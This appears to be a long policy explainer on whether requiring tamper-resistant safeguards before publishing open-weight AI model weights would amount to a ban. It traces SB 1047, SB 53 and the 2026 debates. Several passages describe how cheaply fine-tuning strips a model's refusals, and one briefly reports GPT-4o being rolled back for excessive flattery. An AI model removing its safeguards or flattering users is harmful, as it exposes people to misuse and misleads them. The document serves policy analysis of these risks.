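# Would a tamper-resistance requirement amount to a ban on open-weight AI models?

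## Open weights, removable safeguards and the proposed condition on release

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and change. A tamper-resistance requirement would let a developer publish a capable model's weights only after showing that the model's safeguards survive a stated amount of effort to remove them. Critics call such a rule a de facto ban because, they argue, no developer can meet that condition. Supporters answer that developers should not release a model unless they can show that releasing it is safe. The debate dates back at least to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It intensified again in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model not far behind the best American ones.

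### What publishing the weights allows

A language model consists of a fairly short program that does arithmetic and a very large file of numbers that the program uses. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The file contains all of the model's knowledge and all the behavior its developer trained into it.

Users of an open-weight model get the model file itself, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and users send in text and get text back. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, are now Chinese. The law firm Mishcon de Reya defines open weights as weights that a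 developer publishes without the full training code or data, so a holder can alter the finished model but lacks the full instructions for recreating it. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, credits open weights with making AI more transparent, letting many more people test models for faults, and reducing market concentration.

A company that hosts its own model can add protections outside the model. A separate program can read each question and answer and block the dangerous ones. Staff can watch for patterns of misuse and close the accounts involved. The company can also replace a model that has problems. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm.

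All of this works only because every request passes through the company's machines. Someone with a copy of the weights can run it on their own machine and choose which other programs to run. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but the user can leave it switched off, a step that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues call trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The developer also can't take the copies back. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote, and OpenAI could not have rolled back those copies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, regards this loss of control as the danger in open weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that supporters regard it as the strength, because no single company decides who may use the model or for what.

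### Fine-tuning, tampering and tamper resistance

The safeguards that matter for an open-weight model are therefore the ones inside the file, and whoever holds the file can change it. Suppose a hospital wants a downloaded model to write discharge letters in its own format. Its staff train the model a little further on a few thousand old letters, which shifts the weights slightly, and the model learns the format. This is called fine-tuning, and it is one of the main reasons people want open weights.

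Suppose the developer had also trained this model to refuse questions about growing a dangerous virus. The refusal depends on the same weights as the model's other behaviour, so further training can weaken or remove it. Doing this deliberately is tampering. The hospital might also weaken the refusal by accident, since Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which harmless fine-tuning also brought out harmful behaviour.

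Tamper resistance is the amount of effort, data and computation that tampering takes to succeed. Imagine two versions of the hospital's model. The first was trained on a lot of virology and then trained to refuse certain questions, so a tamperer only has to undo the refusals. For the second, the developer removed the dangerous virology from the training data, which is called data filtering. A tamperer who undoes this model's refusals still has to teach it the subject, which takes more data, more computation and someone who knows what to teach. A developer can also try unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge the model already has.

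The filtered model is harder to misuse but not tamper-proof. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. The effect of a tamper-resistance requirement therefore depends on how onerous is sufficient, which the rule would have to define.

### The parts of a requirement

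To turn the principle that safeguards must resist tampering into a rule, somebody has to decide which models it covers, what kind of attacker the safeguards must withstand, what test result counts as a pass, who must prove that a model passes, and what happens if it fails.

Coverage could depend on the computing power used in training, on general ability, or on tests for particular dangers. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable ones entirely. If a rule defines covered models as those that give dangerous help after tampering, and passes only models that do not, then no covered model can pass, however much safeguards improve. For the test to be passable, the rule has to define coverage by some other measure.

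A tamper-resistance test has to specify how much skill, data, computing and time the assumed attacker has. A test based on an amateur with a rented machine and a free weekend is very different from one based on a state laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that auditors with full access to the weights fine-tune the model adversarially before release and measure the worst it can then do, but the recommendation does not specify how much effort the auditors should put in.

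The best-known standard for what counts as passing is one that a developer set for itself. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025, deliberately fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it posed no greater danger than models already available, and released it. Hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have appeared since. OpenAI's standard did not require the safeguards to survive, because it measured marginal risk, meaning what the release added to what people could already do. A model with no tamper resistance can pass such a test. Petropoulos and colleagues object that the standard keeps changing and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight.

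The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, which will be often. At present the developer alone decides whether to release a model. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability to gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable evaluations. A tamper-resistance requirement puts the burden on the developer, which must produce the evidence and cannot release the model if the evidence falls short. A legislature could instead put the burden on a regulator, which could then block a model's release only after showing that the release is dangerous.

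If a model fails the tamper-resistance requirement, the developer might still host it or give the weights only to verified users. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, proposes a stricter rule, an outright ban on models that fail their assessment, enforced through download platforms such as Hugging Face and through the large cloud companies.

Current proposals specify some of these parts and leave others open. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, comes closest to stating a precondition. It holds that developers should open models "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". That principle puts the burden on the developer but doesn't specify what kind of attacker to test against or what result counts as a pass. Amodei and MacCarthy both want mandatory tests before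 release, but neither specifies whether testers should first try to remove the safeguards. This omission matters a great deal because most developers could hope to pass a test of the model as shipped, with its refusals intact, but a regulator would learn little from it about what a determined holder of the weights could do. Only a test of the tampered model is open to the objection that it amounts to a hidden ban.

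### The argument that the requirement is a ban

The charge comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

1. Release above a certain level of capability requires safeguards that survive determined fine-tuning.
2. No method provides such safeguards.
3. So no developer can release a covered model.

The conclusion follows if "determined" means the same thing in both premises. If it means an attacker with unlimited money and patience, premise 2 is true and will probably stay true, but a legislature would enact premise 1 in that form only if it were careless or wanted a ban. If it means an attacker with a stated budget, a legislature might well pass the rule in premise 1, but premise 2 becomes a claim about the current state of research, which new results could overturn.

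Opponents of the requirement generally accept premise 2 but reject premise 1, because they think no law should contain such a condition. Nvidia organised an open letter in July 2026 that asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Mike Masnick, who quoted the letter in Techdirt (2026), added that legally mandated testing can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. His objection would apply even if premise 2 were false and a good method existed.

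Supporters accept premise 1 as policy but differ over premise 2. Some would accept both premises and the conclusion; the UK AI Security Institute lists keeping the weights of high-risk systems unpublished among the ordinary tools of risk management. Others think premise 2 is premature. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found existing tamper-resistant designs and unlearning methods weak, but think it is far too early to dismiss them. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, says that research on modular training by his company and AE Studio might help make open weights safer. He also argues that testing should determine whether open models add risk.

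The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives a rough idea of what a strict rule would catch. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had experts grade eight developers on 35 indicators, using evidence up to 8 November 2025. One indicator, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", records which developers published weights and with what protection. Seven of the eight had published some weights, and the institute noted no tamper-resistant safeguards for any of the seven. Three of them had published their most capable model. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, added the French company Mistral.

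| Developer | Open weights listed in the 2025 index | Frontier weights published, 2025 index | Frontier weights published, 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | none | no | no |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | no | no |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma family | no | no |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | yes | no |
| xAI | Grok 1 | no | no |
| DeepSeek | R1 | yes | yes (V4) |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | yes | yes (GLM-5) |
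| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3 family | no | no |
| Mistral | not assessed | not assessed | yes (Large 3) |

In 2026 the institute again noted no tamper-resistant safeguards for the three developers that published frontier weights. This supports premise 2 less than it seems to. The institute worked mainly from public documents, and its entries show only that developers released models without such safeguards. Nobody had required the safeguards, so the record doesn't show whether a developer tried to build them and failed or never tried.

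### Three senses of "ban"

If the argument is right, the requirement could be a permanent ban or a temporary one. It would be permanent only if models had to withstand an attacker without limits, because no discovery could satisfy that standard. If the standard involves a limited attacker but current methods cannot yet meet it, the ban would last until the science improves. How long that takes depends on how fast the research moves, and perhaps on whether the rule gives developers a reason to fund it.

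A ban could cover only the most capable models, either permanently or temporarily. It would not affect the hospital's letter-writing model, but its scope may widen over time. Hedlin reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. If a legislature fixed the threshold at the level of today's best closed model, and the gap held, the ban would begin to cover new open models within a year. A threshold that rose with the frontier would avoid this, but it would eventually allow the release of models with abilities that had once seemed too dangerous to publish.

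In July 2026, people were mostly arguing about a different ban, a restriction by country of origin. US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed the open letter against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei, who did not sign, replied that he had "never advocated" a ban. Much of Techdirt's retort concerned his wish to crack down on distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Statements from that month are therefore weak evidence of anyone's position on tamper resistance.

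### Whether any law already requires it

No law in force appears to explicitly require a stated degree of tamper resistance before weights can be published. When MacCarthy described the US federal government's safety review in August 2026, it was voluntary and apparently excluded open-weight models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft bill that would give the federal government that power and put a duty of care on AI companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. The binding Chinese rules that the Future of Life Institute lists alongside its fine-tuning indicator cover privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content.

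An Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires large developers to secure their model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The law protects the developer's own copy from intruders but does not govern what members of the public do to a copy the developer has released.

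European law comes closer to requiring tamper resistance. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice mentions fine-tuning among the attacks that safeguards should withstand. A regulator could conceivably read a tamper-resistance condition into those general duties, but neither text specifies an attacker's budget or a pass mark.

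## California's SB 1047 and the first dispute over a hidden ban

California nearly enacted a general duty of this kind in 2024, and the dispute over it is the best-documented case of the ban argument being made about a specific bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047. The Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists later amended versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then approved the changes by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

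The bill's versions differ on the points that determine whether it was a ban, and some critics kept attacking clauses that Wiener had already removed.

### What the bill demanded

From June 2024, SB 1047 applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. No open-weight model was that large. Meta's biggest, Llama 3.1 405B, was released in July 2024 and took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold, so the dispute was about what Meta could do with its next generation of models.

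The cost condition was a concession. The version that passed the Senate also covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it would have covered more models as training methods improved. Wiener dropped that clause and added the $100 million floor, which exempts larger and larger models as computing gets cheaper. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular AI newsletter and supported the bill, complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that a law designed to strengthen over time would now weaken.

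The bill was aimed at what it called critical harms. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
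- other harms of comparable gravity.

Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against intruders, build the capacity to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. In drafts before August 2024, that protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Those drafts defined the phrase only as less than full or practical certainty. Before release, the developer had to test the model and add safeguards, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained.

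These duties also covered derivative models, including copies modified by outsiders. The 5 June draft stated this most explicitly. It required a developer's tests to allow for fine-tuning by outside experts who were trying to bring out dangerous abilities, and it required the developer to adopt reasonable safeguards to stop people from turning its model into a derivative that caused a critical harm. This was a tamper-resistance requirement, except that it did not specify the attacker's budget. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, shows the old and new wording side by side because the committee was replacing these clauses with more general ones. The new language still required safeguards to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm.

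### Why a developer might have been unable to comply

Suppose Meta trained a model above both thresholds, taught it to refuse requests for help in attacking a power grid, and published the weights. A stranger then downloaded them and fine-tuned the refusals away. In 2024 this took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the leading open models, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defended the bill. Because the stranger used so little computing power, the result would count as a derivative of Meta's model rather than a new model for which the stranger was responsible. Meta would therefore have to give reasonable assurance about this copy before it existed, without knowing who would make it or having any way to take it back.

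Meta could give that assurance if its safeguards would survive the fine-tuning, but it probably had no way to make them survive. Otherwise it would have to show that the model could not contribute much to a catastrophe even with every safeguard removed. A weak model could pass that test without tamper resistance, but if a model had real skill in cyberattacks, Meta would have to keep its weights private.

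Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, wrote in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* in July 2024 that the only way to comply with SB 1047 might be "to not release an open-weight model in the first place". He wrote "might" because he thought the bill had several possible readings. But if one reading exposes a big company to millions of dollars of liability, its cautious lawyers will tell it to act as though that reading is correct.

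The Assembly committee had a similar worry. Under its own amendments, the original developer would answer for any fine-tuning that used less than 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing needed for the bill to cover a model. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. It noted that, according to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, a stranger could start to alter a model using about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training required.

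The committee's remedy was to let a new state body adjust the threshold from 2027. In the same analysis, the committee wrote that the bill "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold". That was true, since a company could still build a large model and run it on its own servers, but it did not address the complaint about publishing weights.

### Critics, a supporter and the truck

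Wiener defended the bill in July 2024 before a sceptical audience at Y Combinator, a San Francisco startup accelerator. "My goal is not to shut down open source," he said. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of machine learning, spoke next and said he "would have a hard time knowing what exactly I would need to do" to comply. Dean Ball made a broader version of this complaint in *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball wrote that the bill required "AI safety standards that simply do not exist", so officials would end up inventing them. He also thought its liability rules would make future open frontier models "challenging, if not impossible".

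Ng's complaint is easier to fix than Lee's. A regulator or a court can eventually specify what satisfies a vague duty, but clearer drafting would not give Meta control over copies of its model held by strangers. In practice the two problems compound each other, because vagueness leads cautious lawyers to assume the worst.

Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might stop some releases and saw nothing wrong with that. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he told Lee. On this view, if Meta cannot give reasonable assurance about a model, the problem is with the model rather than the law.

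Lee agreed that this makes sense if large models threaten human survival. For more ordinary dangers, he compared a model to a truck, which someone can turn into a bomb with fertiliser and diesel fuel. If the law made manufacturers certify that nobody would use their trucks for critical harms, perhaps none could comply, and Lee thought it would be crazy to effectively ban trucks because of a few bombers. A model that can find weaknesses in a computer system can also help the people defending that system, perhaps far more than it helps attackers. Lee could not tell whether a court would let Meta count those benefits in its favour.

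The truck comparison works well against a rule that makes a manufacturer vouch for its customers, but less well against a rule about unreasonable risk, because hardly anyone thinks the risk from selling trucks is unreasonable, given how useful they are. The comparison also depends on a frontier model stripped of its safeguards being more like a truck than a supply of explosives, which was most of what the two sides disagreed about. Ball himself wrote that if models became dangerous enough, something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with them. He did not think the models of 2024 were that dangerous, and he wanted evidence before the state acted.

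### The August amendments

In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments to the bill, many of them similar to ones Anthropic had proposed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed them in his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Three of the amendments addressed complaints about open models. The table shows how the relevant duties changed and compares them with SB 53, the law California passed a year later.

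| Version | Standard for the developer | Strangers' fine-tuning it answered for | Copies it had to be able to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of 5 June 2024 | reasonable assurance | up to 25% of the original training computation | those held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator |
| Committee version, June 2024 | reasonable assurance | up to 3 × 10^25 operations | the covered model, and derivatives the developer controlled |
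| Final bill, August 2024 | reasonable care | until the fine-tuner passed both 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | only those the developer controlled |
| SB 53, 2025 | none prescribed | none | none |

The most important change for open-weight developers was from reasonable assurance to reasonable care. Reasonable assurance required a developer to be able to vouch for its model and the model's derivatives. Reasonable care, a standard already used in negligence law, is about the developer's conduct rather than the result. A developer meets it by doing what a reasonable person would have done in its position, even if things then go wrong. If Meta tested its model properly, used the best safeguards available and sensibly judged the remaining risk to be acceptable, it could comply even if a stranger later defeated the safeguards.

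Brookings thought critics had caricatured the older standard. Researchers at Caltech had called compliance "virtually impossible", but they were describing a guarantee covering every possible use, and the draft expressly did not require certainty. The correction is fair, but it does not help much with open weights, because a developer could hardly offer even modest assurance about a safeguard that anyone could remove for $2.50.

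The $10 million fine-tuning threshold mainly protected startups and universities. Anyone who spent less than that on computing to fine-tune another company's covered model had no duties under the bill, and no agency could lower the figure. The threshold did not protect Meta, because the original developer remained responsible for fine-tuning below it, as Mowshowitz explained in his *Guide to SB 1047*, and tampering is cheap. At first, the effective threshold was higher than $10 million, because a fine-tuner's duties applied only if the fine-tuning also exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. That would have cost about $30 million, based on Lee's estimate that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million.

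The bill's final wording defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy modified with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that *exceeds* $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the $2.50 job. That looks like a drafting slip, since the sponsors' own *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Meta could not have relied much on this gap anyway. The bill separately prohibited releasing an original model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a critical harm, and it required the developer's testing procedure to assess the risks from later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

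The third change narrowed the developer's duty to be able to shut a model down. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued that this duty would "shackle open-source development" because few people would build on a model that its developer might have to switch off. For derivatives, the June text limited the duty to those the developer controlled, but it set no such limit for "a covered model" itself. The August text added that limit, so Li's objection no longer applied. Mowshowitz pointed out that this exempted open models from a safety measure precisely because they could not comply with it. The legislature could have made a similar exemption for fine-tuning by third parties but chose not to.

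### Whether the final bill was still a ban

Under the August text, a developer would assess its own model, publish the weights, and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days. No official had to approve the release, and the text set no budget or pass mark for a tampering test. If the attorney general thought a developer had broken the law, the state would have to sue to enforce it. The state could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent risk. This is much lighter than a rule that requires developers to prove compliance before they publish the weights.

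The bill still prohibited a developer from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It did not define "unreasonable" or exempt open weights. The attorney general could have asked a judge to block a planned release, because the bill's text lists injunctions without requiring that a critical harm had occurred or become imminent. Brookings wrote that the attorney general could not sue before that point, but this is right only about fines. Calvin expected an injunction to be hard to get, because existing California law allows one only against a threat of irreparable injury.

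The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. A developer could therefore probably have published a covered model without tamper resistance if, with its refusals removed, the model provided only such information about weapons. If the model could instead guide a novice through making a pathogen, its developer would know this from the tests the bill required, and would also know that removing the refusals costs only a few dollars. A jury seems unlikely to call that release reasonable. Brookings conceded that a jury might well find that unrestricted release of a dangerous model was not reasonable care. It added that ordinary negligence law might already lead to the same verdict, in which case the bill would have changed little.

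That reply has some force, but SB 1047 went further than negligence law in several ways. It let the state seek an injunction for breach of a specific statute. It also required developers to produce a written assessment each year of the risk that their own protocols would fail to prevent critical harm. Ball called this a mandatory letter in which open developers would confess that their models were less secure than closed ones. In judging reasonable care, a court would also consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If most of those companies kept their weights private, the comparison could easily go against a developer that released them. Ball feared that open developers would face something close to strict liability, meaning liability for harm regardless of fault.

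Mowshowitz disagreed. He argued that reasonable care involves weighing costs against benefits, and that the law does not demand unreasonable precautions. If he was right, Meta could have cited the defensive uses that Lee worried about. But he thought a developer that could not take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place had a real problem with its plan and should stop until it had fixed it.

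The bill was also unclear about marginal risk. OpenAI later justified releasing gpt-oss by comparing it with models that were already available. SB 1047 counted information as public only if people could get it from sources *other than* a covered model, so a developer could not have pointed to a rival's large open model. But in their summary, the sponsors expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway, and a rival's model would be relevant to that question. No court had to decide which reading was right.

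On balance, the August bill probably would have banned open-weight release only for those covered models above 10^26 operations that become seriously dangerous when someone strips their safeguards, not for all of them. Juries would have decided which models were that dangerous. The June version would have caught more models, since it could have blocked a release if the developer could not rule out the danger. Because corporate lawyers tend to be cautious, either version might also have kept some harmless models private.

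### The veto

Newsom did not veto the bill for being a hidden ban. On 17 September he said he was worried about a "chilling effect" on California's AI industry. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, however, Newsom (2024) formally objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The message does not mention open weights, and its complaint about small models would support a rule that covered more open-weight developers.

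Advocates of open models nevertheless claimed the veto as a win. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter in Ng's newsletter, praised several advocates of openness for helping to defeat the bill. Mozilla told Roll Call that the bill would probably have shut out anyone building on open source, from Meta to universities and nonprofits. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that the governor really found the bill too narrow, and noted the heavy lobbying he had faced. Whatever the governor's motives, the veto is poor evidence for either side of the open-weights debate.

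### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the $100 million training-cost threshold with a test of the developer's size, giving companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue more duties than smaller developers. It still requires incident reports and a published safety protocol, now called a frontier AI framework, and it still protects whistleblowers. It dropped the prohibition on risky releases, the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards, the responsibility for derivative models, the shutdown requirement and the yearly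 audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and noted that it set no particular standards for what developers disclose.

SB 53 still covers open-weight developers. Its definition of "deploy", as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights of a covered model triggers a transparency report. In that report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also comply with its own framework. If Meta promised in its framework to attack its safeguards by fine-tuning before every open release, the state could enforce that promise, but SB 53 does not require Meta to make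 it.

Wiener's approach had already changed considerably in an earlier draft, which the committee's July 2025 analysis describes. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The July 2025 draft instead required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model if the release would pose a catastrophic risk. Legislators removed that requirement too before they passed the law.

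## The case that the requirement prohibits release

The argument that critics made against SB 1047 applies to any similar rule. A condition that nobody can meet is a prohibition, even if the legislature doesn't call it one. If the condition is vague, corporate lawyers will treat it as a prohibition too. A tamper-resistance requirement also penalises open-weight models for being easy to modify, which is a large part of why people want them. A legislature that wants to ban these models should therefore do so explicitly and account for what would be lost.

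### Conditions nobody can meet

Advocates of open-weight models think a tamper-resistance requirement amounts to a ban on release, since they know of no model that would pass. In their view, it is like a bylaw that allows garden bonfires only if they give off no smoke. Such a bylaw is in effect a bonfire ban, because nobody can lawfully light one.

The programmer Xe Iaso (2026) made the charge most bluntly in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, under the heading "Mandatory safety testing is functionally a ban". Iaso was attacking Amodei's call for tests on all sufficiently capable models. But a testing requirement differs from the bonfire bylaw because a harmless model can pass. Iaso expected officials to vet models before release and thought this would confine progress to big companies' labs, but didn't explain why a harmless model would fail. The charge fits a tamper-resistance requirement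 much better than it fits Amodei's proposal.

A tamper-resistance requirement that works as a ban today could stop being one, without any change to the rule, if someone developed safeguards that met it. Researchers have made progress towards this. The UK AI Security Institute reports that removing harmful material from the training data can be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, without much loss of performance.

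But attackers' tools are also improving. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that fine-tuning used to require an engineer, but a capable AI agent can increasingly do the engineering. The attacker then needs to supply little except money for computing. A ban that lasts only until safeguards overtake attackers is still a ban, and it could last a long time.

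Supporters also reply that the rule would cover very few models. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, noted that New York's RAISE Act had the same $100 million threshold as SB 1047, which hardly any startup reaches. But Ben Brooks, who writes on AI policy, called such exemptions a "regulatory cliff" close to the frontier in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), and noted that open models had already exceeded the EU's threshold.

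Brooks also reported that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. A rule that stops one release also stops everything people would have built from it, so blocking even a few models can matter a lot. But the figures cover whole families of models, including ones small enough to run on a laptop, which a sensible threshold would exempt.

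### Why lawyers would say no

An uncertain rule can stop a release that a court would have allowed. Suppose a company thinks publishing a model's weights would bring it $20 million worth of reputation and recruitment. Its lawyers believe the release is legal but see a 5 percent chance that a court will disagree, which would cost the company $1 billion. The expected loss is $50 million, more than the release is worth, so the company keeps the weights private.

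The same vague law is less risky for a company that hosts its model, because the company can change or withdraw the model if a court objects. Brooks observed that the emerging customs on reasonable care also mostly reflect the practices of closed developers, the same problem that SB 1047 raised.

Salib rejects complaints about vagueness because they would apply to "literally any law". He also thinks broad standards are useful while nobody knows which precautions work best, because they let the company choose. This is a good defence of vague laws in general, but it doesn't address the difficulty for an open developer, which has to guess correctly before release because it can't correct a mistake afterwards.

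A precise pass mark would mostly solve the problem of vagueness. If a rule is clear enough for everyone to see that no model passes it, the advocates can't also argue at full strength that it is vague.

### The feature that fails the test

A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters uses the same technique as a stranger who trains away its refusals. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Jeremy Howard, who co-wrote an early paper on fine-tuning language models, gave an example that is hard to classify as either customization or the removal of safeguards. Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B answered questions about Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs with the Chinese government's positions. Outside developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version described Taiwan's status as disputed and the detention camps as real.

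Chinese regulators would presumably call that tampering with a safeguard, while most users outside China would call it a repair. If Alibaba had been able to make all of the model's trained behaviour permanent, nobody could have made the change. Howard argued more generally that people use fine-tuning for both good and bad purposes.

However, a rule doesn't have to protect all of a model's trained behaviour. It could be limited to whether a tamperer can get dangerous help with, for example, growing a virus. Data filtering makes such help harder to get without interfering with the hospital's letters or the correction about Taiwan.

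Cybersecurity is a harder case, because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge, and a model without knowledge of how software fails would be bad at programming. So the objection is much stronger against a test for hacking than against a test for biological weapons, where it is fairly weak.

### Howard's distinction between release and deployment

Howard wanted legislators to regulate deployment, not release. He defined release as giving someone else the weights and code, and deployment as running a system that uses them, either for the public or inside a company. Weights do nothing until somebody runs them, so on his account only a deployed system can directly cause harm.

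A rule about release would hardly affect the big closed companies, which deploy their models but rarely release them, whereas a rule about deployment would apply to everyone. Howard thought that SB 1047 as written covered almost no large models, and that if legislators fixed this, the bill would "entirely block" open development of them. He later added a note saying the Assembly's privacy committee had told him the definitions were always meant for systems rather than models.

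Howard is right that weights on a disk hurt nobody. But his remedy depends on the state being able to find and deter the person who deploys the model. This works for a bank or a hospital, which is easy to find and has a lot to lose. A man who fine-tunes a model in his flat to help him make a weapon is also deploying it, but he is already breaking the law. Howard himself wrote that nobody can restrict who gets a released model or what they train it to do. Release is therefore the last point at which an identifiable company has any control, which is why supporters of the requirement want to regulate it.

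Rules about deployment might not spare open models either. Analysts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argue that such rules can be just as onerous, and often more so, because compliance costs discourage people from using the models at all. They are also critical of rules about models, since powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software. Howard's distinction shows that a release rule falls almost entirely on open developers, but not that regulating deployment would be safe enough or even cheaper.

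### What would be lost

The best-known list of benefits is the open letter of July 2026, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition behind it, according to Fortune (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

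The signatories of the open-weights letter were responding to talk of restrictions on Chinese models, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that they never mentioned China. They didn't mention tamper resistance either. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but thought prohibition was the wrong response, and their reasons apply to a de facto ban as much as to an explicit one.

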